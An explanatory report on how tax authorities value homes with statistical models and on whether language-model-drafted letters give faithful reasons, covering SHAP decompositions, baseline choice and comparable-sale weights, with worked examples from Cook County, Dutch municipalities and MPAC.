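# AI-Drafted Explanations of Property Tax Valuations and Their Faithfulness to the Valuation Model

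## How a property is valued for tax and how the result is explained

A property tax needs a value for every property, including the many that have not been sold for decades. An authority cannot send an appraiser to each property every year, so it estimates values in bulk with a statistical model, a practice called mass appraisal. The International Association of Assessing Officers' (IAAO) *Standard on Mass Appraisal of Real Property* (2025) defines mass appraisal as valuing a group of properties as of a given date using common data, standardised methods and statistical testing. The assessed value is the value the authority assigns to a property as the basis for tax.

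Owners want to know how their property's value was set, and tax authorities have begun to use language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own) to draft letters explaining it. Much of the trouble with these letters arises because the program that writes the reasons was not used to set the value.

Offices work this way largely because they have so many homes to value. The Cook County Assessor's Office, in *model-res-avm* (2023), the public documentation of its valuation model for homes in and around Chicago, reports about 1.1 million residential properties to value and about 400,000 past sales to train the model on. The Valuation Office Agency's *How model assisted valuation delivers large-scale property valuations* describes a similar exercise for 1.5 million homes in Wales, which the agency has to place in tax bands for 2028. Small municipalities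 do it too. In Zaltbommel, a Dutch municipality of about 30,000 people, four employees and an outside firm cover about 12,000 homes, according to Gemeente Zaltbommel's account of its 2026 valuations, *Verantwoordingsdocument uitvoering Wet WOZ*.

### From recorded characteristics to a tax notice

The valuation uses a record of each property and a file of past sales. Zaltbommel's records include measurable features, such as floor area, plot size, year of construction and outbuildings, and features that require judgement, such as maintenance and quality, which appraisers score from 1 to 5. The outside firm removes sales that do not reflect the market, such as the sale of a house that had burned down, and adjusts the remaining prices to the valuation date, which in the Netherlands is 1 January of the year before the tax year. The resulting valuation of each property is its WOZ value, which municipalities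 set each year under the supervision of the Waarderingskamer (Valuation Council).

The next step is to build the valuation model. IAAO divides this into specifying the model, which means choosing the characteristics that influence value, and calibrating it, which means using the sales to work out how much each characteristic is worth. The calibrated model then estimates the value of every property, sold or unsold.

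The offices differ in where people step in after the model has run. In Cook County, automatic adjustments come first. One replaces the estimates for near-identical townhouses in the same complex with their average, and another rounds the result, typically to the nearest $1,000. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *How Residential Property Is Valued* explains that analysts then review the estimates neighbourhood by neighbourhood and correct individual properties. The Valuation Office Agency directs its valuers to homes close to the edge of a tax band and to results that stand out on their street. In Zaltbommel, according to the municipality, if the appraiser finds that the model's values are off, the firm changes the model and repeats the step, rather than correcting the model's estimates afterwards as Cook County does.

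Finally, the authority sends a notice. Owners who disagree with the value can file an objection (called an appeal in Cook County), a formal request that the authority reconsider it. Dutch owners have six weeks to file.

### Linear regression and boosted trees

Two families of model do most of the work in what follows. Linear regression is the older and the easier to read. It treats a value as a sum, with a fixed price for each characteristic:

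value = starting amount + (price per square foot × area) + (price per year × age) + (price of a porch, if there is one)

The computer chooses a price for each feature so that the totals come as close as possible to the actual sale prices, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The Cook County Assessor's Office gives hypothetical figures of $50 for each extra square foot, minus $500 for each year of age, and $5,000 for a porch. With an invented starting amount of $200,000, a 40-year-old house of 1,500 square feet with a porch is valued at 200,000 + 75,000 − 20,000 + 5,000 = $260,000. In a model this simple, the calculation itself is the explanation. Anyone with the price list can redo it, and the porch adds the same $5,000 to every house that has one.

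Zaltbommel uses a closely related model. It multiplies floor area by an average price per square metre from comparable sold homes, then adds amounts for land and outbuildings. The price per square metre falls as a home or plot gets larger, and the appraisers' scores raise or lower parts of the total by fixed percentages. For a detached home, scores of 4 each for quality, maintenance, appearance and amenities add 8 + 7 + 7 + 13 = 35 percent to the value of the main building.

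Gradient-boosted decision trees estimate a house's value without using a fixed price for each feature. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the house larger than 2,000 square feet? is it in this neighbourhood?) that sorts houses into groups and attaches one number to each group. A single tree gives a crude estimate. Boosting adds up hundreds of trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

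Suppose the average sale price is $300,000. The model starts by estimating $300,000 for everything. The first tree finds that large houses in one neighbourhood sold on average for $60,000 more than that. The model adds only a fraction of the difference, say a tenth, so those houses now stand at $306,000. It computes the remaining errors, fits a second tree to them, adds a tenth of that, and carries on. In symbols:

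F<sub>m</sub>(x) = F<sub>m−1</sub>(x) + η · h<sub>m</sub>(x)

Here x stands for a house's characteristics, F<sub>m−1</sub>(x) for the estimate from the previous trees, h<sub>m</sub>(x) for the new tree's output, and η for the fraction, which was 0.1 in the example.

The model catches patterns that a fixed price list misses, such as a porch that may add $7,000 in one neighbourhood and nothing in the next. But the value of a porch is not written down anywhere in the model. To find out how much the porch changed the estimate for a particular house, the office needs a further calculation, such as SHAP. SHAP divides an estimate into feature contributions, which are the amounts of money by which each characteristic moves the estimate up or down from a baseline.

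Cook County's move from linear regression to boosted trees illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. Through 2018, the assessor's office valued homes with a separate linear regression model for each township. It used a mix of linear and boosted-tree models in 2019 and 2020, and has used a single boosted-tree model for the whole county since 2021. Boosted trees were consistently more accurate than the alternatives in the office's tests, but the office lists the difficulty of explaining them first among their drawbacks.

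Neither family needs a set of comparable sales, which are sales of other properties cited as evidence of a property's value. Some mass appraisal systems do use them. They select a few similar sold homes, adjust their prices for the differences, and derive the value from the adjusted prices. IAAO lists familiarity and ease of explanation among this method's advantages. A letter that cites those sales is citing what the system used to calculate the value. Cook County's documentation, by contrast, states that its model does not explicitly use or produce a set of comparable properties, although similar homes do shape the estimate.

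### Ways to write the explanation

The simplest explanation is a fixed text. Gemeente Schagen's *Uw WOZ-waarde* (2026), a one-page leaflet, tells every owner in that Dutch municipality that the municipality compares their home with similar homes nearby that sold around the valuation date, and takes differences into account. The leaflet could misdescribe this method, but it can't give wrong reasons for a particular home's value because it contains nothing about individual homes.

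A template goes one step further and fills gaps in a fixed text with data from the record. Whoever writes the template decides once which facts to include and what to claim about them. If the model used no list of sales, the sentence "We based your value on these three sales" is still false in every letter, even with three correct addresses. Because the mistake is the same every time, one careful reader of the template can catch it.

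The office can also give the data to a language model and ask for a readable letter. IAAO wants staff to tailor the explanation to what the taxpayer knows, and doing that by hand for hundreds of objections takes many hours. With a language model, however, the wording varies from letter to letter. The model determines the order, the emphasis and the connecting words, including words like "because" that state a cause. It has also learned generalizations about housing, such as that good schools raise prices and busy roads lower them, and it can add these to the letter even when they are not in the data.

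A language model can also search earlier replies, pick one that fits and adapt it. An official may have approved the original, so the tone and legal phrases are probably sound. But the reasons may not apply, because they were given for a different property in a different year, perhaps under a different valuation model. For example, a 2017 Cook County reply that explained a value by a fixed price per square foot would describe a kind of model the office no longer uses.

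"Generated letter" will mean any letter, reply or explanation to a citizen whose text a language model drafted or selected.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

Reasons are faithful when they match what produced the value, in content, direction and weight. Content means that the characteristic played a part. Direction means that it raised or lowered the value as stated. Weight, which is easier to overlook, means that the emphasis on each characteristic reflects how much it changed the value. A letter about the $260,000 house above could open with the porch and correctly say that it raised the value, but the porch added $5,000 and the floor area added $75,000.

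Reasons are plausible when a reader finds them convincing, so both faithful and unfaithful reasons can be plausible.

The sentence "Your home is in good condition, which supports its value" would give a false reason for an estimate from Cook County's model, even if the home is in good condition and buyers pay more for that. The office leaves condition out of the model because over 98 percent of the properties in its data have the same condition rating, and a rating that hardly varies cannot help predict prices. In Zaltbommel the same sentence could be faithful, because a maintenance rating of 4 adds 7 percent to the value of a detached home's main building. A reader cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful from the sentence itself or from inspecting the home.

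The two terms come from research on explaining AI systems. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes them from a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps users do what they set out to do. Sun also warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misstating the decision process. The thesis deals with language models that explain their own outputs, whereas a tax letter explains the output of a separate valuation model. This makes the tax letter an easier case in one respect, because the office can run the valuation model again, and IAAO's standard asks for models that give the same value when rerun. It is a harder case in another respect, because the language model has only the information about the valuation that the office passes on.

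### Three links between the letter and the tax

The office passes on a summary, called the explanation data, such as a table of feature contributions or a list of sales. The reasons in a generated letter are faithful only if three conditions all hold.

- The letter matches the explanation data.
- The explanation data match the valuation model.
- The model's estimate matches the value that the authority finally imposed.

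A letter contradicts its explanation data when the table shows minus $20,000 for age but the text cites the charm of an older home as a reason for the high value. Anyone can see this by comparing the letter with the table.

A mismatch between the explanation data and the model is harder to spot, because the letter and the table agree. The office may have computed the contributions with a newer version of the model than the one that set the value, or the sales may come from a search tool that played no part in the estimate. Ordinary professional practice makes the second mistake easy, because IAAO wants staff in all cases to be able to produce sales or appraisals of similar properties to "support (or at least explain)" a valuation. Sales that an official looks up afterwards can be good evidence that a value is reasonable, but they do not show how the value came about, so a letter that presents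 them as the cause defends the value without explaining it.

The model's estimate no longer explains the imposed value when something changes after the model has run. For example, the model might value a Cook County townhouse at $310,000, while the owner's notice shows $296,000, the average for the complex. The feature contributions add up to $310,000, so they don't explain the $14,000 difference. Analysts' corrections have the same effect, which is why the Cook County Assessor's Office warns in the disclaimer to its *Home Value Report*, an online account of the model's estimates, that both the value and the characteristics may differ from those on the notice.

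### Why the actual reason matters to the owner

The reason given for an assessed value largely determines what an owner who doubts it will check. The Cook County Assessor's Office, in *Chicago reassessments continue, understand your assessment notice, learn about appeals* (2021), told owners to consider an appeal if the characteristics on the notice were wrong or if the estimated value was well above what the home could sell for. An owner could check the characteristics by measuring the home, for example, and the estimated value by looking up recent sale prices.

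The Waarderingskamer's *Werken met taxatiemodellen woningen* (2023) describes recorded characteristics as the basis of the model's valuation, so errors in them directly affect the value. Suppose a Dutch municipality has recorded 150 square metres for a home that has 130. At €3,000 per square metre, the error adds €60,000 to the valuation. The letter explaining the valuation says that neighbourhood prices rose sharply. The owner checks the sales, finds that this is true, and lets the six-week objection period expire. If the letter had stated the recorded floor area, he might have measured the home.

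A wrong reason can also start a pointless dispute. An owner in Cook County who reads that good condition supports his home's value may collect photographs of a leaking roof to contest a condition rating that the model never used. The Cook County Assessor's Office (2024) tells condominium owners that its decision letter on an appeal takes a couple of months. If a language model also drafts that letter, it may respond to the argument about the roof as if it were relevant, and neither the owner nor the office will have addressed the number that set the value.

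Few owners object to their valuation. In Zaltbommel, 2.37 percent of properties drew an objection in 2025. The rate may be low because the values are good, but it could also be low because owners with a wrong value received a convincing reason to accept it. Where the law requires the authority to give reasons, an objection also has to start from those reasons.

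## Splitting a change in value into its causes

An owner whose assessed value has gone up since last year wants to know what changed. Often several things changed, and the office has to decide how much of the rise to attribute to each.

Last year, the municipality's record for a hypothetical Dutch home showed a floor area of 100 square metres. The valuation model used a rate of €3,000 per square metre, giving a WOZ value of €300,000. This year, the municipality corrects the area to 110 square metres, and the rate rises by 5 percent to €3,150 because local prices went up. The new value is €346,500, a rise of €46,500.

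We can see how much of that came from the market by starting from last year's value and changing one thing at a time. If the rate changes first, the increase of €150 per square metre adds €15,000 across the original 100 square metres. The area correction then adds 10 square metres at the new rate, or €31,500. If the area changes first, the extra 10 square metres add €30,000 at the old rate, and the rate increase then adds €16,500 across all 110 square metres.

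| Order | Market | Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market first | €15,000 | €31,500 | €46,500 |
| Area first | €16,500 | €30,000 | €46,500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | €15,750 | €30,750 | €46,500 |

The results from the two orders differ by €1,500, which is the 10 extra square metres multiplied by the extra €150 per square metre. This amount exists only because both changed, so there is no reason to assign more of it to one cause than the other, and the average gives half to each. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gets the same even split for a model that contains the product of two uncorrelated features.

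A letter that cites only the 5 percent rise in local prices is true and gets the direction right. But it explains only about a third of the increase in the property's value and leaves out the larger cause.

### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players who earn more together than apart. Here the causes are the players and the €46,500 is the winnings. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the formula:

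φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of causes and n is their number. S is a group of causes that have already changed, and v(S) is the value of the home with the causes in S at this year's level and the rest at last year's. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group S comes before cause i. With two causes, every fraction is one half:

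φ<sub>market</sub> = ½ (315,000 − 300,000) + ½ (346,500 − 330,000) = €15,750

φ<sub>area</sub> = ½ (330,000 − 300,000) + ½ (346,500 − 315,000) = €30,750

The contributions add up to the full change in value, here €46,500, however many causes there are. In any single order, the steps lead from last year's value to this year's, so they add up to the whole difference. Every order has the same total, so averaging several orders doesn't change it.

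*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) applies this to cases like the Dutch home, where both the inputs and the function that turns them into an output may change between two dates. When the function is a price list, their method gives the area's contribution as the change in area times the average of the two rates, 10 × €3,075 = €30,750. The market's contribution is the change in the rate times the average of the two areas, €150 × 105 = €15,750.

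They add that averaging is unnecessary where the changes have a natural order. A correction to the floor area should arguably be counted first, because the home measured 110 square metres last year too. Last year's value should therefore have been €330,000, and the market then added 5 percent of that, or €16,500. If the owner had built an extension during the year, there would be less reason to count the area first. Two offices could therefore report different amounts for the same rise, each with a reasonable argument.

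### Why the baseline changes the story

The same formula can divide a single year's estimate among a home's characteristics. Now the calculation starts from a baseline instead of last year's value. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, write the result, which is SHAP, as

f(x) = φ<sub>1</sub> + … + φ<sub>d</sub> + E[f(X)]

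where f(x) is the estimate for this home, the φ's are the feature contributions, and E[f(X)] is the average estimate, the usual baseline. According to *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), this format suits property valuation because appraisers already list adjustments and add them up.

Whether a characteristic raises or lowers a value depends on the baseline. Suppose the rate is €3,150 per square metre throughout the municipality and the average home there has 130 square metres. Compared with that home, an area of 110 square metres lowers the value by €63,000. If the typical home in the neighbourhood has 95 square metres, the same area raises the value by €47,250 compared with that home. Both statements are correct, but an owner can't interpret either one without knowing the baseline.

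The Municipal Property Assessment Corporation (MPAC), which assesses more than 5.6 million properties in Ontario, uses a typical property from the same neighbourhood as the baseline for explaining each estimate. Ellens explains in *Localized Explainability for Machine Learning Valuation Models* that the baseline for every property is normally the average of all estimates. MPAC replaced this average to make the explanation more relevant to the owner's home.

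Slides of the same title by Ellens and Hosseinian set out the method. For each home, MPAC determines a typical property for the neighbourhood, based on the median, and computes Shapley values for both. It then adds up the Shapley values within groups of related features, subtracts the typical property's totals from the home's, and converts the differences into percentages. The idea, which appraisers call the base-home approach, is older than SHAP. R. J. Gloudemans described a version for regression models in 1980. The base home is only a reference point, not a comparable sale, and need not have sold.

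In one of MPAC's examples, the model values a detached home at $1,051,000 in a neighbourhood where the base home is valued at $696,000. The home's larger floor area (2,693 square feet against 1,210) adds 20.2 percent of the base home's value, its higher quality adds 20.1 percent and its bigger garage adds 5.9 percent, while its greater age subtracts 4.0 percent. These and the other adjustments total 51.0 percent, which equals the difference between the two values.

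In the other example, a 166-year-old semi-detached home is valued at $367,000, compared with $469,000 for the base home. Its floor area adds 16.3 percent, but being semi-detached takes off 14.9 percent, its age 10.6 percent, and its location beside commercial property and traffic 4.5 percent. Owners might ask why their home has a different value from the ones around it, and a list like this gives them an answer.

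However, the subtraction can attribute part of the difference in value to a feature that both homes share. Suppose the average home in a city has 100 square metres at €3,000 per square metre, while the rate in one expensive neighbourhood is €4,000. The typical home there also has 100 square metres, and the owner's has 120. These two homes differ only in area, and the owner's is worth €80,000 more. Measured from the city average, the neighbourhood's rate contributes €110,000 to the owner's home but only €100,000 to the typical home, because the extra €1,000 per square metre applies to a larger area. The subtraction therefore attributes €70,000 of the difference to area and €10,000 to the neighbourhood.

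An office can avoid this by using the typical home itself as the baseline, which attributes the full €80,000 to the area. SHAP allows this choice. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, in the version of SHAP it studies, contributions measured against a set of homes are the average of the contributions measured against each home separately.

### Three changes at once

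Explaining a property's value in a single year takes one record and one model, but explaining a change in value takes the records and models from both years. Between the two years, the market moves, and the office corrects its data and re-estimates the model. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that SHAP and similar methods hold the model fixed, so they cannot measure how much of a change in value came from the change in the model.

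An office might try to avoid this by subtracting last year's SHAP table from this year's. Suppose the average home has 90 square metres in both years. For the Dutch home, last year's baseline was €270,000 and the area contributed €30,000. This year the baseline is €283,500 and the area contributes €63,000. The subtraction attributes €33,000 of the rise to area, more than in either order above, and leaves €13,500 for the market. This is because the home was already 10 square metres larger than average on last year's record, and the subtraction counts the price rise on those 10 square metres under area instead of the market.

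Kim and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI-based mass appraisal*, applied SHAP to Korean valuation models for several time periods to see how the contributions of property characteristics changed. This helps explain a market, but it does not split the rise in one owner's valuation into its causes.

The example so far attributes the whole €150 increase in the rate to the market. In practice, the office sets the rate through calibration and may change the model's design at the same time. Suppose the municipality also decides this year that the price per square metre should fall as homes get larger, as it does in Zaltbommel. The difference between €3,000 and €3,150 then reflects both the market and the new design. If the design lowered the rate for this home, the market rose by more than 5 percent, and if it raised the rate, the market rose by less. Correcting the home's area now both adds square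 metres and moves the home into a size range with a lower rate.

To separate these causes, the office has to calibrate last year's design on this year's sales and this year's design on last year's sales, then run every version with both the old and the new area. This gives eight valuations and six possible orders in which to make the changes, and the Shapley value averages each cause's effect over all six. An office that has not kept both last year's model and last year's sales file cannot do this. If it can still run both years' models, it could still separate the effect of the corrected area from everything else, because the two-cause method of Budhathoki and colleagues treats the market and the redesign as one change in the function.

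The causes of a change across a group can differ from the causes for one member, so the owner of a particular home needs a separate calculation. Their case study compared the earnings of 595 heads of household in the United States in 1976 and 1982. Across the group, about 76 percent of the growth came from a change in how characteristics translated into earnings, and 24 percent from changes in the characteristics themselves, chiefly work experience. But for the person whose earnings grew most, changes in characteristics (more experience and more weeks worked) contributed most.

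Changes can also offset each other. If the municipality had corrected the area down to 95 square metres, the value would have fallen only from €300,000 to €299,250. The market would have added €14,625 and the correction would have subtracted €15,375, so a letter saying that little had changed would have left out both effects. Budhathoki and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a rate and an input both switch from plus one to minus one. The output stays the same, and both causes get a contribution of exactly zero. They call such cases contrived.

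### Objections to SHAP, and replies

The longest-running dispute is about correlated characteristics. Suppose a valuation model uses floor area but not the number of rooms, and the two are perfectly correlated in this municipality. One home's large floor area raises its estimated value €40,000 above the baseline. To divide the €40,000 among the home's characteristics, SHAP needs estimates that use only some of them, and there are two ways to fill in the rest.

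The marginal version fills in the characteristics not yet in use from other homes at random. The model does not use the number of rooms, so the number of rooms gets zero and the area gets €40,000. The conditional version fills them in only from homes that match on the characteristics already in use. The area can then be inferred from the number of rooms, so whichever of the two is added first gets the whole amount, and each averages €20,000. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which the conditional version assigns equal credit to a feature the model uses and one it does not. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of each other.

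The weakness of the marginal version is that it requires the model to value homes that do not exist, such as one with 40 square metres and eight rooms. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. For a letter about how a model arrived at a value, the marginal version is better, since the conditional one can name a characteristic that played no part. It is also easier to obtain. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software uses the marginal version, and SHAP's creators, who began with the conditional version, came to favour it. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional version as standard.

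Even the marginal version splits an effect between two features when a model uses both and they record nearly the same thing. For example, MPAC's table for the semi-detached home lists the difference between detached and semi-detached twice, as minus 14.9 percent under one code and minus 1.2 percent under another. A letter that quoted only the first figure instead of the sum would understate the effect.

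Correlation also makes explanations unstable from year to year. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put all the features in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This suits claims about which features matter in general, which the theorem concerns, but it suits a tax letter less well because only one model set the value. The theorem is still a reason for caution when explaining changes in value, since a re-estimated model could attribute less of the value to floor area and more to rooms even if the home stays the same.

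Other attribution methods may give different answers altogether. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be full agreement). Defenders of SHAP can answer that it has a special claim. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out, the Shapley value is the only division with four properties:

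- The contributions add up to the total.
- Interchangeable features get equal credit.
- A feature that never changes the estimate gets zero.
- The contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each.

That is a good argument for averaging over orders, but it leaves open which baseline to use. The third property also holds only for the marginal version.

Some critics object that SHAP misleads even when it is calculated exactly. Suppose a model adds €8,000 to a home's value only if the home has both a sauna and a pool. Half of all homes have a sauna and half have a pool, independently, so the average addition is €2,000. For a home with a sauna and no pool, SHAP assigns plus €1,000 to the sauna and minus €3,000 to the missing pool. But a home without a pool gets nothing whether or not it has a sauna, so the sauna is logically irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley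 Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get credit, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a case in which one gets the largest value, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

Homes with a sauna get a larger addition on average than homes in general, and SHAP measures the home against that general average. But an owner who reads "your sauna added €1,000" will assume that the value would fall by €1,000 without the sauna, when it would not change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued more broadly that SHAP does not match what people expect from an explanation, and advised using it only in narrow settings where its meaning is clear.

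*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no way of reading SHAP values is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the estimate would respond if a feature changed. The proof constructs two models that give a feature the same SHAP value, although near the case in question one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. This is possible because the SHAP value also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far away. In the paper's experiments with neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP came close to random guessing.

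The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. Boosted trees don't meet its conditions exactly, because the proof uses slopes and their estimates move in steps, but enough small steps can approximate a slope. The steps also mean that correcting a home's floor area from 110 to 106 square metres may not change the estimate, even when floor area contributes €30,000 to it, if no tree splits between those sizes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with the feature changed, which a tax office can do because it has the model.

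Günther and colleagues are less pessimistic about SHAP but want the provider to state what readers can conclude from it. In their example, SHAP values for similar patients suggest that a model's predicted risk of heart disease rises with age. When they change only one patient's age, the predicted risk falls, because the contributions of the other features also depend on age. This cannot happen in an additive model, where each feature has its own separate effect. For other models, they propose an "explanation card" that shows how much the prediction can change when one feature changes, and includes a warning when the SHAP values cannot be used to judge this.

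### What a letter may claim

If contributions are one defensible division among several, a letter should not present €15,750 as the true amount that the market added. It can still include much about the Dutch home that does not depend on the method of division. The recorded area went from 100 to 110 square metres and the rate from €3,000 to €3,150. Whichever change is applied first, the area accounts for about two thirds of the rise in value and the market for about one third. If the record still showed 100 square metres, this year's value would be €315,000, which can be found by running the model once, without dividing the rise.

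A faithful letter could therefore read: "Your property's value rose by €46,500. About two thirds of the increase is because we corrected your floor area from 100 to 110 square metres. The rest is because prices per square metre rose by 5 percent. With the old floor area, the value would have been €315,000."

If the letter gives exact contributions, it should name the baseline and say that the amounts depend on the method of calculation. A phrase like "compared with a typical home in your neighbourhood" is enough to name the baseline. The office has to choose the method before it sees the result. Otherwise, it could pick the order of calculation that makes the market look most important. The amounts in the letter also have to match the ones the office calculated, because a language model can misreport figures from a correct table.

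A feature's contribution doesn't show how much the value would change if the feature were corrected. If floor area contributed €30,000, an owner who proves a smaller area won't necessarily get a proportional reduction, so the office should run the model with the smaller area before promising one. Contributions also don't show that the value is right, since SHAP divides any estimate into contributions, whether or not it is accurate.

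When the ranking of the causes depends on the order or the version of SHAP, the letter should not call any of them the main reason. It can give a range for each cause or combine them, as in "the new model and higher sale prices together added about €16,000".

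## Which comparable sales influenced the value

Feature contributions divide an estimate among the characteristics of a home. An assessor's office can also divide it among past sales, which is closer to what owners ask about. According to Chi Hack Night's *Generating 1.9 Million Static Web Pages*, the announcement of a talk by the Cook County Assessor's data team, most people want to know which sales and characteristics the model used to value their home.

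For many valuation models, the part that a sale played is a definite number, because the estimate is a weighted sum of sale prices:

estimate = k<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + k<sub>N</sub>y<sub>N</sub>

Here N is the number of sales, each y is a sale price, and each k is the weight of that sale. The weight is the amount the estimate would change for each €1 change in that sale price. For example, if a sale has a weight of 0.02 and its price had been €10,000 higher, the estimate would be €200 higher.

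### Weights in three kinds of model

In linear regression, every sale has a weight, and some weights are negative. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, give the weights as the rows of the matrix H = X(X<sup>T</sup>X)<sup>−1</sup>X<sup>T</sup>, where each row of X holds the characteristics of one sold home. The sale prices do not appear in this formula, so the weights depend only on what the homes are like. With floor area as the only characteristic, the weight of sale j in the estimate for a home of area x is

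k<sub>j</sub> = 1/N + (x − x̄)(x<sub>j</sub> − x̄) / Σ<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average area of the sold homes. Suppose homes of 80, 100 and 120 square metres sold for €250,000, €300,000 and €360,000, and the office wants to value another home of 120 square metres. The weights are −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, and the estimate is about €358,300. If the smallest home had sold for €6,000 more, the estimate for the large home would be €1,000 lower. That sounds perverse, but a higher price for the small home means that extra square metres are worth less.

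A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained separately on a random sample of the sales. Each tree sorts the home into a final group, called a leaf, and gives it the average price of the sales in that leaf. The forest's estimate is the average over all T trees, so the weight of a sale is

k<sub>j</sub> = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> (1/n<sub>t</sub> if sale j is in the home's leaf in tree t, otherwise 0)

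where n<sub>t</sub> is the number of sales in that leaf. (A sale that the random sample contains twice counts twice.) *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, or *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) in full, is one of two papers that bear on these weights.

It proves that a closely related version of these weights are never negative, add up to one and reproduce the forest's estimate exactly. The other, *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023), notes that a sale gets zero weight if it shares no leaf with the home in any tree.

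This can happen to the sale next door. Suppose an owner's home was built in 1978 and has a floor area of 118 square metres and a plot of 290 square metres. The forest has three trees, each with one question. The first is whether the floor area is 120 square metres or less, the second is whether the home was built before 1980, and the third is whether the plot is 300 square metres or less. The owner's home lands in the "yes" leaf of every tree. To keep the example small, all three trees use the same five sales.

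| Sale | Floor area | Year | Plot | Price | Leaves shared | Weight in forest | Weight in boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 m² | 1965 | 200 m² | €300,000 | 3 of 3 | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| B | 115 m² | 1972 | 450 m² | €360,000 | 2 of 3 | 22.2% | 21.7% |
| C | 160 m² | 1975 | 280 m² | €435,000 | 2 of 3 | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| D (next door) | 121 m² | 1981 | 310 m² | €395,000 | 0 of 3 | 0% | −7.6% |
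| E | 105 m² | 1995 | 250 m² | €330,000 | 2 of 3 | 22.2% | 23.1% |

The three trees give €330,000, €365,000 and €355,000, so the forest's estimate is their average, €350,000. Sale D is the best match by ordinary standards, but it has no weight because it falls just on the other side of all three thresholds from the owner's home. The estimate would still be €350,000 if sale D had sold for a million euros. Sale C has a weight of 22 percent, although it is 42 square metres larger than the owner's home. A forest with hundreds of trees would probably give sale D some weight, though perhaps much less than its similarity suggests.

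Boosted trees are harder, because each tree averages the errors that the earlier trees left instead of the prices themselves. Geertsema and Lu prove that the estimate is still a weighted sum of sale prices, provided that the office trains the model on squared errors and holds the structure of the trees fixed. Every sale starts with a weight of 1/N, because the model starts from the average price. Each tree then changes the home's weights as follows:

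k<sub>m</sub>(x) = k<sub>m−1</sub>(x) + η · average over the sales i in the home's leaf of [e<sub>i</sub> − k<sub>m−1</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)]

Here k<sub>m</sub>(x) is the list of weights after m trees, e<sub>i</sub> is a list with a one for sale i and zeros elsewhere, and η is the fraction of each correction that the model adds. Negative weights come from the subtraction.

The last column of the table applies this to the same three questions with η = 0.5. The estimate is now about €345,700, and sale D has a weight of −7.6 percent, so if that house next door had sold for €10,000 more, the owner's estimate would be about €760 lower. Sales C and D share a leaf in the first tree, so a higher price for D raises the running estimate for C. The second tree then has a smaller error to correct at C, and the owner's home shares that correction. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only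 five sales and a large η, but it shows why counting shared leaves gives only an approximate measure of influence for boosted trees. Sales B, C and E each share two leaves with the owner's home but have different weights, and D shares none but still affects the estimate.

Even a weight of exactly zero doesn't prove that a sale played no part. The computer set the thresholds using all the sales, and without sale D it might have split the homes at different thresholds. Geertsema and Lu therefore distinguish a sale's weight from the effect of removing the sale and retraining the model. To test whether examples with higher weights also have larger effects, they ranked the training examples in 20 datasets by weight, removed the top ones, retrained the model and measured how far the prediction moved. Compared with three other methods for boosted trees, their ranking did best on 14 datasets and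 tied for best on four.

The calculation is fast enough to run for each letter. With 300,000 training examples and 100 trees, computing the weights for ten predictions took about 3.5 seconds, so a thousand objections would take about six minutes. However, if the trees train on random subsets of the sales, LightGBM, the software that Cook County uses, does not show which sales each tree used. Geertsema and Lu's program therefore requires every tree to use all the sales.

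### How Cook County finds comparables

The Cook County Assessor's Office counts shared leaves. It developed this method to answer the question "What comparable sales did you use to value my property?" and demonstrates it on a public set of home sales from Ames, Iowa.

The demonstration starts with a single tree. The target home was built in 1997 and has 1,629 square feet of living area on a 13,830-square-foot lot. The tree's estimate of its value is $184,306. The office takes ten sold homes from the same leaf, built between 1959 and 2008 on lots of 7,837 to 19,645 square feet. "Any appraiser seeing these comps would probably laugh at you," the office writes. The tree has too few questions to separate these homes, so they all get the same value.

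The office then adds a second tree, which changes the target's value by $3,322. Eight of the ten homes still share a leaf with the target in both trees. With ten trees, none of the homes shares every leaf, so the office scores each one by the percentage of trees in which it shares a leaf with the target. Two homes score 60 percent, two score 50 percent and the rest score 20 percent or less. The top two are from 1998 and have nearly the same living area as the target.

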